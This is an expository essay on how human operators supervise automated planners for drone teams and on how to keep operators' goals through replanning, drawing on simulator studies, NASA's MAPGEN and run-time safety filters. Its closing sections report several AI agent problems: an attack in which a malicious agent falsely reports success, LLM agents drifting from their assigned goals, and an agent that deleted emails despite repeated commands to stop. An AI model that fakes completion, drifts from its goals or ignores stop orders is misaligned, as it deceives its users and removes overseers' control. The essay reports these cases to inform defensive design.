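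Cummings and Mitchell regard that display as the closest of the four to management by consent. But the match is loose, because participants had to arm and fire the weapons themselves rather than approve an action the software had prepared. The result is therefore better evidence against distracting advice than against management by consent.

The fourth display used management by exception. People using it attacked cancelled targets more often than those with the plain timeline or the suggestions, although a message had announced each cancellation. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept what a computer does without looking for signs that it is wrong. But participants made only eight such errors in the whole experiment, people using the plain table also made more than those two groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell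 advise against management by exception where a mistake would have very serious consequences, as with weapons, but think it may suit reconnaissance. This advice is sensible, but more because of those consequences than because of the eight errors.

Consent offers little protection if the operator misunderstands the proposal. In one study, thirty pilots flew simulated descents under management by consent. They often failed to notice that an air traffic control instruction contained incompatible goals, or that the automation was carrying it out wrongly. Time pressure made this worse. The pilots were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

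Under management by exception, the operator must also judge when an objection is justified. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would manage the exceptions. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that an aircraft needs restricting, but waiting may leave too little time to solve the problem.

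### When "no" meant "not yet"

Baxter and Richards report that operators in QinetiQ's trials felt pressed to answer when the system requested approval. If they were unsure, they rejected the proposal, and were later annoyed that it never returned. While the system waited for an answer, it didn't gather information that might have helped the operator decide.

The same thing could happen in the valley. Aircraft 3 detects a figure among the trees and asks permission to track it. The picture is blurred, so the operator presses "reject". Five minutes later, the walker's family calls to say the walker was wearing a red jacket, and the operator remembers a patch of red in the picture. The software has discarded the proposal, and the aircraft is now two kilometres away. Leaving the request unanswered would not have helped much, because the aircraft would have continued along its strip without taking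 a better picture.

The operator who pressed "reject" might have meant that the figure wasn't the walker or that the picture wasn't clear enough to tell. The button records the same answer in both cases. A "not sure" button would separate them, and the software could then repeat the request later. But people can get into the habit of approving repeated requests.

Baxter and Richards report observations from trials but no performance figures, so their account does not show how often operators rejected proposals they were unsure about, or how much this harmed their missions. They do identify a weakness in the design that a count of approvals and rejections would not have revealed.

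### Goals that operator and system hold jointly

The remedy that Baxter and Richards propose is for the operator and the system to hold certain goals jointly. They draw on the joint persistent goal, a concept that the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990 to explain how members of a team stay committed to something together. Let p be the goal and q the reason for pursuing it. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve p if:

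- the members mutually believe that p is not yet true
- they mutually believe that they all want p to become true
- each member keeps p as at least a weak goal until they all mutually believe that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q no longer holds

Mutual belief means that each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A member with a weak goal is either still working towards p or has privately concluded that p is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. In the second case, the member must try to make the others aware of this conclusion, so no member may quietly give up on a joint goal.

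For the figure among the trees, p could be "we know whether this is the walker". Aircraft 3 then has a reason to fly lower and take a clearer picture before it asks for permission to track, so its request includes evidence. The goal stays open if the operator is still unsure. If the family's call shows that the figure cannot be the walker, the operator has to enter this, or the aircraft will go on investigating.

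Gathering evidence may delay the search, because a low pass takes the aircraft away from its strip. The software also selects the pictures the operator sees, which gives it some influence over the answer.

Taken literally, the definition also prevents the operator from ending the goal alone, because the team must reach a mutual belief before anyone is free of it. A designer can avoid this by setting q to "the operator still wants this". Cancelling the goal then makes q false, and the system only has to be told. Strict mutual belief is impossible to reach over a radio link that may lose messages, since every confirmation would itself need confirming, so in practice an order and one acknowledgement have to suffice.

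### Subordinate or teammate?

The concept of a joint goal comes from research on teams, and researchers disagree on whether a machine should be a team member. A teammate has some say in what the goals should be, whereas a subordinate may report that an order is impossible but otherwise carries it out.

In *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, White (2003) expects people to keep some degree of control over unmanned combat aircraft. White argues that how people and machines share decisions depends on political constraints as well as on the machine's intelligence. More capable software would therefore not automatically gain more authority.

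The best argument for keeping the software subordinate is that if it and an operator jointly choose a target that turns out to be a school bus, only the operator can answer for the choice. The operator therefore has good reason to want software that either follows an order or reports that it can't. Negotiation would also make the group harder to control, because a refusal would be, in Ramadge and Wonham's terms, one more event that the supervisor cannot disable.

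Experience with software that infers its user's goals gives this side some support. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, reviews "associate systems", which observe what a pilot or commander does, estimate the goal and act to further it. Users cannot see the system's model of their intentions, so they have difficulty redirecting the system when its estimate is wrong. Schneider proposes that agents estimate how an operator wants the work done, by ranking the qualities the operator cares about most. The agent would then adapt its methods to the operator without choosing the mission. In a study with simulated remotely piloted aircraft, software estimated these rankings with an accuracy that Schneider judged acceptable by a rule of thumb.

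Supporters of treating agents as teammates start from the fact that no operator knows everything. In *Navigating Team Cognition*, Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023) want to move from an "operator model", in which people explicitly control the system, to a "teammate model", in which agents can make certain decisions. They propose a shared display of goals, their dependencies and their chances of success. In their example, one person, two ground robots and a drone must deal with a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The drone can look for a remote detonator or watch for an ambush, but not both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the software shows how this affects the convoy and suggests alternatives, such as a diversion. Carraway and colleagues present this as a concept and leave testing whether it helps teams replan to later work.

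The best argument for treating automation as a teammate comes from airline cockpits. After a series of accidents caused by crew error, the industry developed crew resource management, which trains pilots to draw on the opinions and abilities of everyone in the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues extend this approach to automation in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. A co-pilot who sees a mountain ahead and silently follows the captain's order is of little use, and so is an aircraft that detects the walker on the bridge but leaves when ordered to by an operator who hasn't seen the picture yet.

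Research on goal reasoning aims to build agents that could raise such an objection. These agents compare events with what they expected from their plan, look for an explanation when the two differ, and consider whether to change their goals. Such an agent could respond to the order to leave the bridge by sending the picture and asking whether the order still stands. *Goal reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013) collects eleven papers from a workshop on the subject, the third in a series that began in 2010.

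The cockpit example also weakens the contrast between the two positions, because a co-pilot may object while the captain keeps the final decision. A subordinate machine could be allowed to do the same. The harder disagreement is over what the machine should do if the operator insists despite the objection or cannot answer.

Taylor and colleagues consider the most extreme case, a fighter pilot who has lost consciousness or any sense of which way is up. An aircraft that waited for this pilot's orders would fly into the ground. In US Air Force records for 1991 to 2000, spatial disorientation accounted for 20.2 percent of the most serious class of mishaps, with 60 deaths. Pilots nevertheless accepted only guardedly a "safety net" that could take control from them, and the idea of overriding their authority "proved hard to sell".

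Taylor and colleagues again proposed a contract. The pilot agrees before the flight that the flight controls will go up to level 4 if the pilot shows signs of incapacity. At that level, the computer recovers the aircraft unless the pilot revokes the action. If the pilot can still cope, Taylor and colleagues prefer warnings and assistance that keep the pilot in control. Their scheme depends on software that can reliably tell whether a pilot is incapacitated or still able to cope, which they acknowledged did not yet exist.

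A milder case in DroneResponse came out of discussions with the US Navy. Drones normally fly home when their batteries run low. If a drone that can float has found a person overboard and no other drone or rescue unit is near, the software would turn this function off so that the drone lands in the water and serves as a beacon. Agrawal and colleagues would still let a person turn the function back on and bring the drone home.

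## What do people do when the planner keeps proposing new plans?

An operator who must approve every important change has time to examine only a limited number. After the aircraft fails at 14:30, the valley planner could find a slightly better plan each time the wind shifts. If it asked for approval every 30 seconds, the operator would get 60 requests before the 15:00 deadline, while also searching pictures for the walker. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a series of experiments on how people handle repeated requests like these.

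### The OPS-USERS test bed

The experiments used a simulator called OPS-USERS, which Cummings, How and colleagues describe in detail in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. One person supervises a rotary-wing aircraft, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy those that are hostile.

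Only the operator may approve a weapon launch or identify a target as hostile, friendly or unknown. Refuelling is entirely automatic. The vehicles can choose their own search patterns, but the operator can add search tasks in places that seem promising.

A planner at the control station proposes which tasks to include, and the operator must approve each new plan before the vehicles receive it. The vehicles then divide the approved tasks by auction. Each vehicle bids the number of points a task would add to its own schedule's score, and the highest bidder gets the task. If searching a strip of the valley would add 10 points to aircraft 2's schedule and 7 to aircraft 3's, aircraft 2 would search it. Vehicles may later swap tasks without the operator's approval, and the operator can never assign a task to a particular vehicle.

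In the valley, this arrangement would let the aircraft decide which of them watched the bridge. A plan that left the bridge unwatched would need the operator's approval, and the aircraft would follow the old plan until the operator gave it.

When the planner has a better plan, a button flashes green and an alert sounds. Pressing the button opens a comparison screen with three schedules: the current one, the planner's proposal and a working copy. The operator can drag a missing task into the working copy to see whether the planner can fit it in. If it can't, the task pops back out. The operator then accepts one of the new schedules or keeps the current one. The researchers call this whole step "replanning" even when the plan stays the same, but "review" is a clearer name.

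### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

OPS-USERS could typically produce a theoretically better plan every 10 seconds. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often the system should prompt the operator to look at a new plan. Thirty-one people each carried out three ten-minute missions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 prompts per mission. Participants could also review plans at any other time.

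Workload was measured as the share of the mission a person spent on tasks such as identifying targets, answering messages and reviewing plans, not counting time spent just watching. Rapid reviewing raised workload and worsened overall performance.

Performance was also worse when the operator and planner lacked "consensus", meaning agreement about when to consider a new plan. A statistical analysis identified nine "consenters", who reviewed plans when prompted. The other 22 participants ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and performed significantly worse.

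Consenters did not have to agree with the plans, and they changed about 30 percent of them. An operator in the valley who opened every proposal and put the bridge watch back each time would count as a consenter, but one who ignored the prompts would not, even if the planner proposed exactly what they wanted. The measure is therefore weak evidence of whether operator and planner share the same goals.

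It also doesn't show that following prompts improves performance, because people chose whether to follow them. Consenters tended to have more experience with video games, which might have helped them keep up with the prompts and find targets. Some of the others may have ignored prompts because they were already struggling.

In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), about 35 percent of participants found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", which led to a later experiment on adjustable priorities.

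### What people added to the planner's work

Cummings, How and colleagues compared the nine consenters with a "perfectly obedient" operator, one person who opened every proposal when prompted, accepted it unchanged and never added a search task. This operator completed 27 trials, nine at each prompting rate.

| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30 percent more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
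| Targets found | Up to 50 percent more, and over 20 percent more at every rate |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People were better than the planner at judging where an undetected target might be and when to search an area again. Tracking depended more on fast calculation, and the planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time.

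The 50 percent figure is a better guide to what a good operator can contribute than to what an average one does, because Cummings and colleagues left out the 22 participants who had performed worse. Unlike the obedient operator, the consenters also changed the proposed plans and created their own search tasks, and the comparison cannot show how much each helped. If most of the benefit came from the search tasks, operators could contribute a lot without reviewing many plans.

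### Why frequent prompts lowered performance

Part of the explanation is that reviews interrupt other work. The experiment used a single display, so the comparison screen replaced the map. To respond to a prompt, the operator had to leave one task, compare schedules, and then remember what they had been doing.

But this may not explain the whole effect. The consenters were busy for an average of 44 percent of the mission, well below the 70 percent at which earlier studies found performance could drop significantly. Their workload did not differ significantly between prompting rates, yet they found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds.

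The vehicles' own behaviour may also have played a part. They searched when they had time to spare, and new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan. Longer gaps between plans therefore probably left more time for searching. The obedient operator's vehicles did cover more area as the gaps grew, and reduced overload can't explain this because that operator had no decisions to make. This evidence is weak, however, because the overall effect of the prompting rate on area was not statistically significant.

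Frequent planning can also produce changes that hardly matter. A planner may rank one plan above another because it scores 1 percent higher, even if the operator would be equally happy with either. OPS-USERS was designed to alert the operator only if a plan's predicted score was at least 10 percent higher. A threshold like this reduces interruptions, but it works well only if the score reflects what the operator wants.

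### Letting operators set the rate

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial to choose how often the planner prompted them. They could set it anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute missions, which started with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

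| Starting interval | Missions in which the operator never moved the dial | Mean interval over the mission | Median interval over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The dial's starting value strongly influenced the intervals people chose, which Clare and colleagues call a framing effect. Participants found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds than at any other starting value.

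The number of reviews does not easily explain these differences, because participants opened the comparison screen about equally often on average, whatever the starting interval. The average interval they set on the dial also didn't correlate with any measure of performance. Alerts may disrupt people's work even when they don't respond to them, but the experiment did not test this.

An earlier report on the same work, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking. The best replanning rate may therefore depend on which goal matters most at the time.

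Workload did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals, whereas in the first experiment it had been higher with more frequent prompts. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial helped people regulate their workload. This is plausible, but the missions in the second experiment were also longer, and 16 of the participants had used the simulator in an earlier study. The dial did not improve overall performance. Designers still have to choose its starting value carefully, since many operators will not change it.

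### Letting operators change what counts as a better plan

A dial changes how often the planner prompts operators, but not which plans it proposes. The planner chooses plans by scoring them with a formula called an objective function. In the third experiment, reported in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the weights in this formula during the mission.

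The new formula scored plans on five quantities: area covered, search or loiter tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel efficiency. Quantities the operator selected had a weight of 1, and the others had a weight of 0.05, except for hostile targets destroyed. That quantity had a weight of 0 unless selected, so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission.

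In the valley, suppose the score is a weighted sum of the share of the valley searched by 15:00 and the share of the hour that an aircraft watches the bridge. After the failure at 14:30, the planner compares two plans.

| | Keep the bridge watch | Move that aircraft to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the valley searched | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Share of the hour with the bridge watched | 1.00 | 0.50 |
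| Score with only "search" selected | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Score with both selected | 1.83 | 1.50 |

With only "search" selected, the plan that abandons the bridge scores about 16 percent higher, so a 10 percent threshold would not stop the planner from proposing it. With both quantities selected, the other plan scores higher. But the weights only rank the plans and do not forbid either.

Clare and colleagues divided 30 participants among three interfaces. One had fixed weights, one let operators select a single quantity with radio buttons, and one let them select any combination with checkboxes. Everyone did two 20-minute missions, one with the same instructions throughout and one with instructions that changed every five minutes.

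None of the interfaces led to significantly better overall performance, as measured by area searched, targets found, time tracked and hostile targets destroyed. But people with checkboxes rated their own performance and confidence the highest. They were also better than those with fixed weights at reclassifying unknown targets after receiving new information. They tended to answer questions about the mission more accurately too, which Clare and colleagues take as evidence of greater situational awareness. Adjusting the weights did not noticeably add to participants' workload.

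People using radio buttons changed the weights an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for those using checkboxes. Selecting one quantity helped when the instructions had a single priority. During the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the priority was finding targets, the radio-button group found the most. But three members of that group later destroyed a hostile target while the instructions still prohibited it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suspect that having to switch weights so often made mistakes more likely, although three cases are too few to be sure.

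Greater confidence without better results could make people less careful. It's also possible that the operators were pursuing something the researchers didn't measure. Clare and colleagues describe a small planning study by Forest and colleagues in which six people were told to maximise the value of their targets and minimise mission time. By those two measures, they produced the best plans when they could not change the weights. Afterwards, they said they had also considered other factors, such as risk.

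Adjustable weights did not make the planner easy to understand, either. Some participants complained that vehicles sat idle while tasks remained unassigned. One participant who had checkboxes reported feeling "like I had to trick it into doing things". The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the planner's proposals.

### Automation bias

Operators may also accept the planner's proposals without checking them because of automation bias. Clare argues that this bias can arise when people cannot tell how a planner reached its solution or whether the solution is the best one, especially under time pressure. They may then lose track of the situation, and their own skills may decline.

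The perfectly obedient operator, an extreme case, approved every plan. A human formally made each decision, but nobody used the operator's knowledge to improve the search, so it found fewer targets.

In the first OPS-USERS experiment, though, most participants had the opposite problem: they ignored at least some of the prompts. Both automation bias and neglect weaken approval as a safeguard. Operators who ignore proposals may need fewer or more useful ones, while those who accept everything need a reason to look more closely.

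The OPS-USERS experiments did not test whether participants would notice a dangerous proposal. A larger study of software agents has since done so.

### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running commands that could do harm. When requests are frequent, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". At the time of the post, users accepted 93 percent of the requests.

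The approval rate was 97 percent in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

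Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. This is strong evidence that people check less carefully as requests accumulate, although testers may have been less cautious in a test environment than with their own files.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, but still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers or staff depend on.

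When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual permission requests. People may think harder about plans, which would favour the OPS-USERS approach of having the operator approve the set of tasks while the vehicles work out the details. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a rejection may be a matter of taste. The figures don't show how many dangerous plans users would catch.

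People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports results from an Anthropic study of Claude Code published in early 2026:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions are approved automatically | About 20 percent | Over 40 percent, by about 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5 percent | About 9 percent |

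Experienced users thus appear to move from approving actions in advance to watching and intervening, much like a shift from management by consent to management by exception. More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision, since a user who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting. Manual approval was also the default (study text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026), so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped using it.

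### From students to trained operators

Most of the evidence from OPS-USERS comes from young people with little training. Participants in the study with the dial averaged 23.6 years old, and about a third had some military experience. Participants in the study of adjustable weights were students and researchers, only one of whom had served in the military. Their training was meant to make them proficient in 45 minutes.

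Training probably won't remove the conflict between reviewing plans and doing other work, because an operator can't study a schedule and a target picture at the same time. The professional testers' results suggest that working in a relevant field does not prevent careless approvals either. A default setting will probably influence trained vehicle operators too, although these experiments do not test this.

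But they may respond differently to the planner's proposals. Someone who knows which factors the planner uses could recognise a plan that is strange but sound, or one that rests on a bad assumption. Experience could also make people more sceptical. In the first experiment, participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and such attitudes were associated with poorer performance. But Clare and colleagues cite an OPS-USERS experiment in which military experience made no difference to performance or workload.

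The best prompting interval for one system can't be applied directly to another. A 45-second interval worked well in some comparisons with four simulated vehicles, but other vehicles might move more slowly, or their operators might have more pictures to check. The simulations were also unusually reliable. In the study of adjustable weights, sensors never missed a target within range or reported a false one. Real planners will sometimes receive wrong information, so checking their proposals is probably more valuable than it was in these experiments.

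Real missions can also last much longer than 20 minutes and include long periods when little happens. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) studied prolonged low workload as a problem. In the dial experiment, people often shortened the 120-second interval, possibly because they were bored. An operator on a quiet eight-hour watch might welcome a prompt that would be a nuisance during a search.

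## How can an operator's goal survive automated replanning?

An operator who can't study every new plan needs to know that the bridge watch will still be in the next one. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles could divide the approved tasks among themselves but could not drop any of them. Many planners have more freedom, and a goal can disappear from their plans in several ways.

| How the goal is lost | Example in the valley | What the operator may see |
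|---|---|---|
| New tasks outweigh it | A possible campsite scores higher than the bridge | A plan with a better total score |
| The planner reinterprets it | "Over the bridge" comes to include a very wide circle | "Watch active" |
| The planner drops it as infeasible | No aircraft has enough fuel, so the planner leaves out the watch and schedules everything else | A valid plan with one task fewer |
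| It gets lost in a language model's growing context | The order is far back in the text, or a summary has left it out | Nothing unusual |

### The bridge watch in numbers

Suppose two aircraft must finish their strips, and the planner has one other aircraft to assign. The planner chooses the work with the highest total value, and the bridge watch is worth 5.

| Value of the watch | Other work for the same aircraft | What the planner does |
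|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Keeps the watch |
| 5 | A possible campsite, worth 8 | Drops the watch |
| 9 | The campsite, worth 8 | Keeps the watch |
| 9 | A distress flare, worth 10 | Drops the watch |
| 9 | Two short tasks, worth 5 each | Drops the watch |
| Hard constraint | Anything | Keeps the watch, or finds no plan |

Raising the value from 5 to 9 stops the planner from dropping the watch for the campsite, but the planner would still drop it for the flare, or for two minor tasks if one aircraft can do both. To be safe, the operator would have to set a value higher than the total value of any other tasks the aircraft could do in the same time, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.

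If watching the bridge is a hard constraint, the planner discards every plan that leaves the bridge unwatched before it compares any values, so even a task worth 1,000 cannot outweigh it. But if the free aircraft has only ten minutes of fuel and no other aircraft can relieve it, every plan breaks the constraint. The planner must then report that it has no feasible plan, and preferably which constraints conflict. If it deletes the constraint to get a plan, it drops the goal without telling the operator. Since the aircraft are already in the air, the planner also needs a fallback that the operator accepted beforehand, such as "finish the current strip and return".

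### Locked tasks and small repairs

An operator can also lock a task, which fixes one part of the plan and lets the planner change the rest. Locking "aircraft 2 circles the bridge until 15:00" prevents the planner from sending aircraft 2 to the campsite. But if aircraft 2 fails, the locked task fails with it. Under the hard constraint "at least one aircraft over the bridge", the planner would have to send another aircraft, because the constraint protects the result rather than a particular step.

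A less rigid method is to change as little of the old plan as possible. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared repairing a plan that no longer fits the situation with planning again from scratch. Repair kept more of the old plan and was more efficient. Fox and colleagues call the similarity between old and new plans stability, a term that *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) traces to an analogy with control theory.

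Their measure counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If π₀ is the old plan and π₁ the new one, the difference is

D(π₀, π₁) = |π₁ \ π₀| + |π₀ \ π₁|

A smaller D means a more stable plan. The three possible repairs for the 14:30 failure, which left two strips without an aircraft, compare as follows.

| Repair | Actions removed | Actions added | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 leaves the bridge and searches the two strips | 3 | 2 | 5 |
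| The other two searchers take one extra strip each and finish at 15:15 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody searches the two strips | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The stability measure ranks keeping the bridge watch above moving aircraft 2, but it ranks leaving part of the valley unsearched highest. It therefore protects an operator's goals only if the planner first rejects plans that fail to achieve them. Some planning researchers argue that a new plan should keep the commitments made under the old one, even if the two plans look different. That would be closer to what the operator wants for the bridge.

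Small repairs help an operator who has already checked the old plan, because only the changes need checking. AMBIPOM's users could also limit the changes by replanning only a selected part of a plan.

### Constraints for the Mars rovers

NASA's MAPGEN planner combined constraints from its users with small changes to the plan. It helped ground staff prepare each day's activities for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could carry out, so some had to be left for another day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how the staff kept control over what went into the plan.

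Users entered "daily constraints" in a separate constraint editor to record what the scientists needed, such as at least 30 minutes between atmospheric measurements. MAPGEN stored the planner's own decisions as "expedient" constraints. For instance, if the rover could not drive and move its arm at the same time, the planner had to put one before the other. A user moving an activity in the plan could use a command that relaxed the expedient constraints until the move was complete, but the daily constraints stayed in force. The two kinds of constraint are similar to operator-specified and internal goals.

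MAPGEN limited changes by keeping a reference schedule, which it updated as the plan developed, and staying as close to that schedule as the constraints allowed. If a user moved an activity to 11:00, the planner left it there unless a constraint or a later user decision required moving it.

MAPGEN could still leave out a requested activity. To keep waits short, it limited its search for a way to fit each activity into the plan, based on the activity's priority, and rejected the activity if it reached that limit. A longer search might therefore have found a place for a rejected activity. An operator needs to know whether the planner has proved a goal impossible or stopped looking, because more time might help only in the second case.

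MAPGEN was also poor at explaining conflicts. When an activity did not fit, the explanation could involve hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used such explanations while building plans. Bresina and colleagues worked on summaries that were typically ten times shorter. Users also wanted to keep part of a plan unchanged, but MAPGEN offered no way to lock it. They could not work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule either, because the designers never got the chance to build that function.

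MAPGEN could automatically plan a whole day with nearly as many observations as possible. But users rarely chose this option because they found the plans hard to explain at the approval meeting. They preferred to add a few goals at a time and check the result. This approach suited a mission with 19.5 hours between receiving data and sending commands, but the valley operator has only half an hour.

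### Limits below the planner

The protections described so far work inside the planner, so they fail if the planner is faulty. Run-time assurance puts a filter between the controller and the vehicle. The filter checks each command just before the vehicle executes it, and the check does not depend on how the controller chose the command.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe filters for satellites that a neural network controls. Each safety limit has a function h(x) that is zero or positive while the vehicle's state x is within the limit. One kind of filter switches to a simple backup controller when the desired command would lead outside the limits. Another changes the command as little as possible:

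u_act = the permitted command u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖²

Here u_des is the command from the controller and u_act is the one the vehicle carries out. A command is permitted if it satisfies a condition of the form

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that increases with h. The closer the vehicle is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

For the ridge, let h be an aircraft's distance south of it in metres, and let α(h) = 0.1h. The aircraft may fly north at up to 30 metres per second when it is 300 metres away and up to 10 when it is 100 metres away, but it may not fly north at all once it reaches the ridge. If the planner orders 20 metres per second at 100 metres, the filter cuts the northward part of the speed to 10. The filter would keep the aircraft south of the ridge even if the planner had lost every record of the rule.

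In the satellite programme, operators can set the limits, rank them and switch them on or off. Hobbs and colleagues found more ways for operators to direct the filter than the neural network, for which operators mostly choose among versions trained in advance. They also found that a network trained with the filter can learn to depend on it in risky situations unless the training penalises the network each time the filter intervenes. They left testing the interface with operators to future work.

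The filter is better suited to preventing bad outcomes than to getting tasks done. Engineers call the first kind of requirement safety (something bad never happens) and the second liveness (something good eventually happens). A filter can keep aircraft 2 within 200 metres of the bridge, but it can't find a relief aircraft when the fuel runs low or ensure that the search is finished. Hobbs and colleagues report a proof that a spacecraft controlled by a neural network would always eventually dock with another, but only for a simple two-dimensional case.

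### Policies that bind replanning

Teams of software agents need different limits because they act by using tools and passing information to one another. A malicious or compromised agent could word a problem report so that the orchestrator adopts a new plan. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets agents trigger replanning but not write instructions for the planner.

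The user submits a task together with a task policy, which is a list of the capabilities the agents may use. Each agent also has a policy that limits who may receive its output. If a subtask fails, the agent can't explain the failure to the planner in its own words. It has to choose from a fixed list, with entries such as "input artifact absent" or "endpoint access denied". The planner then proposes a repair made up of seven operations:

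- run a subtask again
- change its instructions
- change its capabilities
- give it to another agent
- insert a new subtask
- remove one
- change which earlier results a subtask receives

The orchestrator leaves completed work alone and rejects any repaired plan that breaks a policy. If the planner needs a capability outside the task policy, the user has to authorise it.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that each contained an unexpected obstacle, such as a broken document reader. In 820 further trials per model, one agent was malicious. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no defence of this kind, and ControlValve, which derives its rules from the task before work starts.

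| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attacks blocked, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% | 41.4% | 79.9% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% | 84.3% | 50.1% |

Kaer blocked the most attacks but completed far fewer tasks than the undefended system. A fixed list can't include details the planner may need, such as where an agent found a reference to the missing data. Kaer also replans only when an agent or the system reports a failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful attack was to skip the work and report success, which worked in 34 percent of trials. Having a language model also check agents' outputs raised the share of attacks blocked.

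The policies limit what agents may do and who may receive their results, but they don't specify which goals the plan must keep. A repair that removed the bridge watch would pass every check if the remaining subtasks used permitted capabilities. When an agent reports that no result can satisfy its constraints, the first repair Kaer suggests is to relax or rephrase the constraint. To protect a goal, the policies would also need to list the results that no repair may remove.

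### How language-model agents lose their goals

When a language model does the planning, the operator's goal is one passage in a growing body of text. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to change.

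The drift score compares the share of the budget invested in line with the goal in an undisturbed run, φ_b, with the share under pressure, φ_e:

GD = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if the result is negative

An agent that goes from 80 to 60 percent has a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, the four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions.

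Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But some of them drifted when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal when their context included a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the tests. This is a particular risk for teams in which one agent continues another's work, because the record of that work may influence the agent more than its instructions do.

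#### When a summary leaves out the rule

A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears the limit, the software usually replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, asked the software agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete emails anyway, despite repeated commands to stop. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Yue's explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

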